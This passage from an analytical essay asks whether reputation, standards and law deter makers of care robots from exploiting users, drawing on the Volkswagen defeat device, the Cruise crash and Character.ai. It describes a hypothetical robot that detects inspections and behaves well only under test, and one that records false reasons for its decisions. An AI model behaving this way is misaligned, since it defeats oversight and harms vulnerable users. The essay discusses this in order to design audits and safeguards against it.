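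They used a defeat device, which is software that makes a product behave well in tests and differently in ordinary use. American law defines the term more narrowly for cars. The plea agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice describes it as a feature that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and weakens the pollution controls in normal driving, without an accepted reason such as protecting the car from damage.

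Regulators test a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car follows a standard pattern of speeds that the regulators publish. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern and ran the pollution controls properly during the test. On the road, it cut them back so far that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

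Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. According to the indictment, they explained this to two managers, who encouraged them to go on hiding the software. In 2014 the engineers improved it so that the cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. The software also began checking the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. Volkswagen sent this change to cars already on the road and described it as an update to fix durability and emissions problems.

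A care robot could recognise an inspection in much the same way. An inspector's test flat might have no family photographs, no visitors and an occupant who asks 40 questions in an hour. A robot would also have a defeat device if it withheld its evening sales pitch in such a flat and made it everywhere else.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. No owner is known to have noticed. The cars drove well, and a driver can't measure nitrogen oxides while driving.

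Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on the road and compared it with the exhaust measured on rollers. In March 2014 they published results showing large discrepancies for the Volkswagens.

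The numbers didn't reveal the defeat device, because a fault could also have produced them. Regulators in California and Washington spent the next 18 months asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and its employees replied with data meant to suggest innocent mechanical problems. The company admitted using the device in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels for sale. By then it had been selling cars with the device for about seven years.

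The researchers had some advantages that an investigator of care robots would lack. They could get a car without the manufacturer's help, and they were measuring a gas that had a legal limit, whereas there is no legal limit on how tired a customer may be when a robot offers her a fall alarm.

### What Volkswagen lost

The Department of Justice lists the penalties and settlements that Volkswagen had agreed to in the United States by January 2017:

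| Payment | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | 2.8 |
| Civil penalties for pollution and false customs declarations | 1.45 |
| Civil penalty over loans for the cars | 0.05 |
| Settlement for cars with 2.0-litre engines | 14.7 |
| Settlement for cars with 3.0-litre engines | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **20.0** |

The Los Angeles Times (2017) gave a similar total of about $21 billion, which includes the cost of repairing or buying back the cars. The payments in the table come to about $34,000 for each American car, more than many owners had paid for their cars. By 2020 Volkswagen put the worldwide cost at more than €30 billion.

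Cheating looks like a bad bet when exposure is this expensive. Suppose Volkswagen expected to make $2,000 in profit on each car, or $1.18 billion in total. If it stood to lose $20 billion, even a 6% chance of exposure should have been enough to deter it.

But Volkswagen probably didn't expect to lose $20 billion. When shareholders sued it, the company pointed out that the highest comparable American fine had been $100 million, which Hyundai and Kia paid in a case involving about 1.1 million cars. If managers had expected to lose only about $100 million, cheating would have been profitable even with certain exposure. American penalties are also hard to predict from the harm done. General Motors paid $900 million, about a third of Volkswagen's criminal fine, over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths.

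Volkswagen's losses from customers turning away are harder to estimate. Its shares fell by more than a third in two trading days after the American accusation became public, but the fall reflected investors' guesses about future fines as well as future sales.

Sales are a better guide, and worldwide they recovered within a year. The Volkswagen group sold about 2% fewer vehicles in 2015 than in 2014. In 2016 it sold 10.3 million, nearly 4% more than in 2015, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell from about 349,000 in 2015 to 323,000 in 2016, then partly recovered in 2017.

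At a profit of $2,000 a car, those 26,000 missing American sales would have cost Volkswagen $52 million. Damage to its reputation didn't cause all of the lost sales, since the company had stopped selling new diesels there. Volkswagen may also have had to offer discounts to keep its customers, which this figure leaves out. But the true loss would have to be nearly 400 times $52 million to match the $20 billion in the table.

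In a 2005 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly compared the market value companies lost after environmental violations with the legal penalties. The two were of similar size, which leaves little room for a separate loss of reputation. But in later research on companies that had falsified their accounts, Karpoff found that the reputational loss was several times the legal penalties. One likely reason for the difference is that false accounts cheat investors, whom the company needs for its next loan or share sale, while pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the company.

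### Who else paid

The scandal also damaged other companies' reputations. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated its effect on German carmakers outside the Volkswagen group. On average, consumers valued these carmakers' vehicles $2,057 less, and annual sales fell by 34.6%.

BMW's recorded American sales fell by only about a tenth in 2016 and those of Mercedes-Benz barely changed, so the second figure depends heavily on an estimate of how many cars these companies would have sold without the scandal. Still, even a much smaller effect would be a large loss for companies that had no part in Volkswagen's scheme.

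Customers may have suspected that other German diesels had the same problem, and they were partly right. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American accusations that it had cheated on emissions too.

If newspapers reported that one care robot had been exploiting its owners, families might stop buying all care robots, including those from honest companies. A company deciding whether to cheat has no reason to count its rivals' losses, so the fear of exposure would restrain it less than it should. But the risk of losing sales gives honest companies a reason to investigate their competitors, and they would know better than most people what to look for.

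The employees who decide to cheat don't bear the whole loss either. According to the indictment, the manager who approved Volkswagen's software left his post in 2011, four years before the company confessed. An engineer may worry more about missing next month's deadline than about his employer's reputation years later. Prison threatens employees more personally. American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, and that December a judge sentenced one of them to seven years.

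### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, lost its permit much faster. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

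Cruise told regulators and journalists about the collision but not plainly about the dragging. According to a review by lawyers Cruise hired, its staff played officials a video of the whole incident the next day. But a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned what it was supposed to show. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

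In November 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, admitted to filing a false report with the federal road safety regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the business a month later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

The fine was tiny compared with the loss of the permit, which halted the company's driverless business. Because the state stopped the service, nobody knows how many passengers would have chosen to stay away.

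The case also points to a weakness in Vanderelst and Winfield's argument. A company that fears for its reputation has a reason to prevent harm, but once the harm has happened it has a reason to hide it. Hiding the harm probably damaged Cruise more than the crash itself, which a human driver had started. A maker of care robots that discovered an embarrassing pattern in its sales logs would have the same reason to hide it, and nobody outside the company would have a video as evidence.

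The Cruise car misunderstood what had happened and followed a rule that would have been sensible after a minor collision. Nothing suggests that anyone programmed it to put the woman's life second, so Cruise should not be treated as a company that chose an unethical setting. The scandal alone did not end the business either. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash.

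### Character.ai

Character.ai is closer to the companion robot, because it sells conversation. Its app lets people chat with characters, many of them designed by users, and in 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued it in 2024, alleging that the app was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, and early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five of the cases. In January, Kentucky became the first state to sue it over harm by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

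Character.ai's revenue was rising, which suggests that damage to its reputation had not driven its customers away. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, takes the figures from a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive. Subscriptions brought in $0.6 million a month in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising grew from $0.5 million a month to $2.5 million in just over a year, and all of that growth came after Garcia had sued.

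According to the declaration, subscriptions grew partly because of extra marketing. Revenue might also have grown faster without the lawsuits. But customers and advertisers evidently did not abandon the company. About 12 million people a month were using the app, for an average of two hours a day.

The company failed because it spent far more than it earned. In August 2026 it had revenue of $5.3 million and was losing $8–9 million a month, so its monthly costs were around $14 million. Computing made up 45% of costs, or more than $6 million, so the company would have lost money that month even if it had paid no lawyers or staff. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

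A company in that position needs new money from investors, and the lawsuits and regulators frightened them away. This kind of reputational damage can put a company out of business if it loses millions every month. It would matter less to a profitable manufacturer of care robots, which could pay its own bills. The chatbot company also faced competition from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to CNN, and lost top talent, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy*.

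In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its talent, including the two founders, who returned to Google. So the people who had built the app, and the investors who shared in that payment, had their money before the lawsuit. The people who gained were largely different from those who later bore the loss, whereas the deterrence calculation treats the company as one person who does both.

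The app may well survive. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says a buyer has bid more than $32 million for it and will keep it running. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. The buyer is also paying for the Character.ai name, which it probably wouldn't want if the public had turned against it.

The lawsuits did change the product. The company added notices directing users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. These are real improvements, but the company made them after several families had sued and while politicians were investigating.

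As with Cruise, none of this proves that there was an unethical setting. The companies that settled avoided a verdict on the families' claims, and the app's manipulative replies to goodbyes may not have been deliberate.

### When reputation works

Judging by these cases, reputation restrains a manufacturer best when people can see the harm, know who made the product and can switch to another, and when the people harmed are its buyers. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning meets all these conditions. The care robot falls short on most of them.

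The woman can't see the harm, because it shows up only across many homes. A journalist might recruit 50 owners and note when each of their robots first offers the alarm. Suppose the robots are active for 12 hours a day and the owners are tired for the last three. If the timing were random, about 12 or 13 of the 50 offers should fall in those three hours. If 40 did, chance could not explain it. But the company could reply that it makes offers in the evening because people are less busy then. The journalist would find this as hard to disprove as the regulators found Volkswagen's claims of mechanical problems, because the evidence that would settle it is in the company's logs.

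The manufacturer's name is on the robot, so people would know whom to complain about, but they might still not know whom to blame. The company could say that the behaviour came from a language model it had bought from someone else, or that the care home had chosen the settings. Volkswagen couldn't blame anyone else so easily, because it had designed the engine and written its software.

Switching is also harder for the woman than for a driver, who can trade in a Volkswagen for a Toyota and lose little except money. She would lose the robot's memories of her, and she might prefer a robot that occasionally exploits her to one that doesn't know her. If manufacturers had to let customers move those memories to a rival's robot, leaving would be easier, but another company would then also know when she is tired.

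The last condition depends on who pays. If the woman bought the robot herself, she is both customer and victim. If her daughter bought it, the daughter would probably be furious to learn about the sales pitch, but she is even less likely to notice it, and she may be glad that her mother has an alarm. A care home is the worst case because it might receive a commission on every alarm, and residents who dislike the robot can't easily move out.

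Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer will fix the problem either. The talking bunny and teddy bear failed PIRG's tests in 2025. The harm was easy to demonstrate, the makers were known, and parents could buy something else, but a year later only the teddy bear's maker had fixed the problem.

In the example of the woman's robot, the invented company earned an extra £144,000 a year by moving its offer to the evening. If all of that is profit, it has gained £432,000 after three years. Suppose a newspaper then exposes it and 2,000 of its 10,000 customers leave, each of whom would have brought in another £300 of profit. The company loses £600,000, so the fear of exposure should deter it only if it thinks the chance is above 72%. If fewer than 1,440 customers would leave, the practice is profitable even if the company is certain to be found out.

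A large electronics company with a famous name might lose sales of phones and televisions as well as robots, so it would probably be more careful, as Vanderelst and Winfield expect. But for a small manufacturer whose customers are old, attached to their robots and unlikely to read about the scandal, the threat of lost sales is weak. A government could strengthen the deterrent by making the company disclose its sales logs, which would raise the chance of exposure, or by fining it several times what it gained.

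## What standards and laws require of manufacturers

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. Joanna Bryson and Alan Winfield were among them. The group drafted five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, and posted the rules online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues later published them in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (2016).

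The group rejected Asimov's laws as a model because he wrote them for robots to follow. They argued that a robot is a tool, so rules should bind the people who make and use it. One of their rules is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one Britain keeps for cars.

Under the rule on exploitation, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". Boden and colleagues give an example similar to the care robot. Once an owner is attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the owner's family for them.

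The rule doesn't clearly cover the evening sales pitch, because the robot could tell the 82-year-old woman only the truth about the fall alarm and still choose the hour when she is least likely to refuse. Boden and colleagues found this rule the hardest to word. They also wanted people to be able to find out what a robot "was really manufactured to do", possibly from a public database. An accurate entry for the woman's robot would probably have discouraged her daughter from buying it.

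The group meant the rules to inform debate, not to serve as law. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would deliberately build a robot that breaks the law, but Volkswagen was already selling cars with its defeat device.

### Assessing ethical risks

The British Standards Institution (BSI) built these principles into BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, think it was almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. BSI published it in April 2016 and replaced it with the current edition in March 2023. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) describes the new edition as a revision to help users identify ethical risks.

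BS 8611 takes its method from safety engineering. A team lists what could go wrong, judges how serious each risk is, and decides how to reduce it. The standard extends this from physical injury to "ethical harm", which the 2016 edition defines as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. That edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. It suggests remedies for each hazard and ways to check that the remedies work.

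Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear that recognises a child's face, tells stories and chats. One hazard is addiction, as the child might play obsessively and neglect her family. They rate this risk as medium and suggest exploring a function that limits playing time by making RoboTed need sleep.

Another medium risk is that the child comes to believe RoboTed has feelings for her, so the proposed remedy is to stop it from saying things like "I like you". This conflicts a little with the remedy of having the bear need sleep, because a bear with needs can seem to have feelings too. A team that works through the hazards one at a time could miss this conflict.

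The method can also lead a manufacturer to give up a selling point. RoboTed lets parents watch and listen from elsewhere, and Winfield and Winkle thought the risk of parents relying on this feature was high enough to justify removing it.

A team assessing the care robot could list its ability to tell when its owner is tired as a hazard. The risk is that she buys things she doesn't need, and a careful team would rate that risk high because the opportunity comes every evening. The team could ban offers after six o'clock, or ban all selling, and then check when robots make offers in a sample of homes.

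But the team works for the company, and Winfield and Winkle admit that the process is subjective and succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. A team whose bonuses depend on alarm sales may not think of this hazard. It could also use the definition of ethical harm as an excuse, because paying £20 a month for an unnecessary alarm doesn't obviously damage anyone's psychological well-being.

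### Designing for values

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, starts while a company is still deciding what its product is for. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give the example of two voice assistants. In 2017, if a user said "I am so sad", an American Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle her, while its Russian counterpart replied that nobody had said life was fun. Each company had built a view of how to treat sad people into its product, perhaps without thinking about it.

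Under IEEE 7000, the team and representatives of the people affected answer questions drawn from three moral theories. The questions cover what good and harm the product would do if many people used it, how it would affect people's characters in the long run, and which principles are too important to give up. Students who did this for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 63 values that its platform could promote and 54 that it could violate.

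The team groups these values into clusters, and executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters. Engineers then turn the values into requirements, preferably with testable thresholds. For the care robot, the value might be the woman's freedom to refuse, and the requirement might be that the robot never repeats an offer within 90 days of a refusal.

One ranking criterion is that the company doesn't use people merely as a means to an end. That should rule out the sales pitch, but the company applies the criterion itself. The standard also calls for an open project culture and a commitment to ethical values from the organisation's leaders. A company that met those conditions would be unlikely to exploit its customers anyway.

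### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, is easier to test. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who drafted it, explain in *IEEE P7001* that it grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, the draft levels for two of the groups were roughly as follows:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
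|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves | A recording of the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
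| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

With a level 3 robot, the woman could ask why it had brought up the alarm at that moment. The drafters define transparency as honest information about the causes of a decision, so "You mentioned falling" would not qualify if the real reason was the time of day. In 2021 they thought such explanations were beyond the state of the art. A language model can now easily produce explanations, but they may be false.

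A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single stakeholder group, so a care robot with a suitable manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a product "compliant" without listing its level for each group. If the manufacturer leaves out the list, the user's family would have to know enough to ask for it.

### Related standards, published and unpublished

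IEEE has since published standards closer to the care robot's work. IEEE 7014, from June 2024, covers technology that detects or simulates emotions. In 2026 IEEE added a companion document, 7014.1, for general-purpose AI marketed as partners or assistants. Its 29 recommendations, summarised in Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, include designing for wellbeing instead of time spent on the app, and avoiding manipulation, flattery and "engagement tricks".

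The standard most relevant to the sales pitch, IEEE P7008, is still a draft. It would cover nudges, which IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* defines as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. Companies would have to produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. IEEE authorised work on it on 15 June 2017, the same day as a standard on fail-safe design, which was published seven years later (IEEE, 2024). IEEE's *PARs Under Development* also lists an unfinished project on trust between people and robots in homes and schools.

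### How a voluntary standard can change conduct

These standards are voluntary, but customers can insist on them. IEEE published a standard in 2025 to help governments buy AI systems responsibly. Suppose a city council wants 2,000 care robots and will buy only from a company that lets an outsider check its sales logs. At £300 profit per robot, the contract would earn the company £600,000, more than four times the £144,000 a year that the invented company made by moving its offers to the evening.

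Courts can also use a standard when they decide what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. The Emotional AI Lab recommends that they treat IEEE 7014.1 as "evidence of what reasonable design looks like". The woman's lawyer could ask why the company ignored the advice against exploiting emotion. But a company that followed a weak standard could cite it in its defence.

Insurance seems less useful here. An insurer might charge less for a robot with a good risk assessment because it expects fewer injury claims. But customers who don't know a robot has exploited them make no claims, so the insurer has little reason to care about the timing of sales offers.

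Certification by an outside body could help buyers who can't inspect a robot themselves. It works better with IEEE 7001, whose levels of transparency an inspector can test, than with BS 8611, which offers guidance but sets no pass mark. Under EU law, if a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for a particular law, regulators presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

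McStay (2026), who chaired the group behind IEEE 7014.1, concedes in *Intimate Functionality* that a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement requirements or compliance guidance.

There is little evidence that robot makers use these standards. The examples accompanying the draft of IEEE 7001 are RoboTed and a fictional vacuum-cleaner company. The Wikipedia article *Value-based engineering* lists uses of the IEEE 7000 method, including a Vienna city platform, a training provider's software and a project on cultured meat and seafood. Companies may use the standards without announcing it, but then customers can't take that into account.

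Industry can also weaken a standard while engineers are writing it. About 70 people worked on IEEE 7014.1, and IEEE standards require broad agreement. A robot company can pay an employee to attend two years of meetings and argue for looser wording, while the people who will live with its robots mostly can't. Even a strict standard may fail if the product behaves differently during testing, as Volkswagen's cars did.

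### The ethical black box

In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. Such a device might mitigate the risk of an unscrupulous manufacturer, though Vanderelst and Winfield wrote in 2018 that no technical steps would. Charisi and colleagues wanted a single standard recorder to be mandatory in driverless cars and to record, among other things, the internal states of the car's ethical software.

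*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the device, which can store sensor readings, movements, conversations, and the robot's decisions and reasons, all with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't change the robot's behaviour. Once the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

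The draft would need changes before its records could be used to catch a dishonest manufacturer. It requires each record to include the time but makes it optional to record decisions and the reasons for them. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which can reveal accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new one.

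The bigger problem is that the recorder is for investigating accidents. Winfield and Winkle thought RoboTed would need to keep only the last few hours of data, which might be enough to explain why it had hurt a child but not to reveal the evening sales pitch.

A separate log of sales offers would be easy to keep. At ten offers a month and 200 bytes per offer, ten years of records would take up 240,000 bytes, less than a typical photograph. The log would also intrude less on the woman's privacy than recordings of everything she said.

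To make the log hard to alter later, the robot could calculate a new code after each offer:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *rₙ*)

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous code, and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. If the robot sent the latest code to an independent body every night, the company couldn't change an old record without creating a mismatch.

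The company could still make the robot record a false reason. An auditor could test for this by giving a copy of the software the same conversation at 10 a.m. and 9 p.m. If the software offered the alarm only at night, the recorded reason, "She mentioned falling", would be incomplete.

### Open settings and outside audits

The public database that Boden and colleagues suggest could include each robot's settings. The company would publish them, and anyone could compare the code for the software in the woman's robot with the code for the approved version. That would stop the company from giving inspectors one version and customers another, but it would not catch a single version that detects inspections and behaves differently during them.

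Auditors could get around that by examining logs from real homes, chosen at random without warning. Suppose the company makes evening offers only to the most vulnerable 5% of its owners. If the auditors examine 50 homes, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

They would still have to recognise the pattern, which might take several months of offers from each home. Published settings would also reveal less about a robot that runs on a large trained model.

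Vanderelst and Winfield are right that a manufacturer can defeat a safeguard it fully controls. Recorders and audits are more promising if outsiders choose which homes to audit and can get the data without the company's permission. A large buyer could secure these rights by contract, but for robots sold to individual families, they would probably have to come from the law.

### The law in December 2026

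Several laws apply to care robots or soon will. The example in the table is a robot that offers its owner a fall alarm when she is tired.

| Law | Applies from | Does it cover the sales pitch? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Indirectly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
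| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Only if it causes injury or certain other damage |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly 11 December 2027 | No, apart from a limit on data |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | 12 December 2007 | Probably |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Already in force | Probably |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | No |
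| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | No |

The AI Act has two bans that may cover a robot whose unethical settings are exploited for profit. One forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and the other forbids purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator has to prove this effect, but not that the company meant to exploit anyone's vulnerability.

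Significant harm would be difficult to prove. An alarm at £20 a month costs £240 a year, which is a lot of money for only some pensioners. Under the Act's preamble, financial harm can count and harm can accumulate, so several years of unwanted payments might qualify. The ban on manipulation also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could consider all 600 extra subscribers together. But the regulator would still have to show that the timing was manipulative, and the company would reply that it was ordinary advertising.

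The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. If the robot company has a turnover of £10 million, it could be fined at most £700,000. Three years of evening offers would earn it £432,000, so the fine alone would deter it only if it thought it had at least a 62% chance of having to pay the maximum.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks, keeping automatic logs and allowing for human oversight, would make the pitch easier to investigate. Before selling the robot, the company would have to show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the law. This puts the initial burden of proof on the company, though in many cases it can carry out the assessment itself instead of using an outside body.

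The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recognising emotions, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain safety laws. The woman's robot could fall into the first group if it inferred from her voice that she was sad. Inferring that she was tired would not put it there, even if it exploited her tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

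### Safety, liability and security

The Machinery Regulation covers robots with powered moving parts. Manufacturers must show that their robots are safe, including that contact with them won't cause undue psychological stress and that their safety software resists corruption. A robot could meet these requirements and still try to sell people an alarm subscription every night, because an unwanted subscription isn't a safety hazard.

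The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. A claimant would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

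The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not money she spent on an alarm. Suppose the company raised the robot's threshold for reporting falls because each emergency call cost it money, and she then lay on the floor for six hours with a broken hip. She could claim for any injury that the delay made worse, even if she never found out who chose the threshold.

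The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to show that their products resist unauthorised access and to provide security updates. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. These requirements address hacking and don't stop a company from changing its own robot. The Act does limit a product to the data necessary for its intended purpose. A regulator might therefore ask why a pill-reminding robot records the hours when its owner rarely says no, but the manufacturer largely decides what the intended purpose is.

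### Consumer protection

The EU law most likely to stop the sales pitch is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers selling in general. It bans practices that distort customers' decisions, including aggressive selling that uses undue influence. If a practice mainly affects people who are foreseeably vulnerable because of their age or infirmity, regulators judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. They don't have to prove significant harm, but they must show that the timing was unfair and likely to change what people bought.

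Britain has similar rules, and since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them, without going to court first. In June 2026, the British government also announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, which would not protect an 82-year-old. McStay thinks the government is wrong to focus on romance when the harm comes from designs that make people dependent.

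In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To show that the sales pitch is unfair, the commission would have to prove that the pitch causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The commission counts small losses to many people as substantial, so this test suits the case better than the AI Act's exploitation ban. The woman can't avoid a tactic she doesn't know about, though the company could argue that its alarms prevent serious injuries.

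A customer can't sue under the federal law, but many states let customers sue under state consumer laws. The threat of action by the commission is also weaker than it looks, because the commission often can't get customers' money back until it has won an order against the company.

State laws on companion chatbots are more specific but cover less of the problem. California's law applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, which would probably include the care robot. If a reasonable person might mistake the system for a human, the operator has to say that it is AI. The operator also needs a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and has extra duties towards children. None of these rules prohibits an evening sales offer. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but would have to prove both the violation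 and the injury.

New York's law, which the state's attorney general enforces, also requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Operators must remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The robot could meet this reminder requirement by starting its evening chat with a statement that it is a computer program with no human feelings, and then offer the woman the fall alarm.
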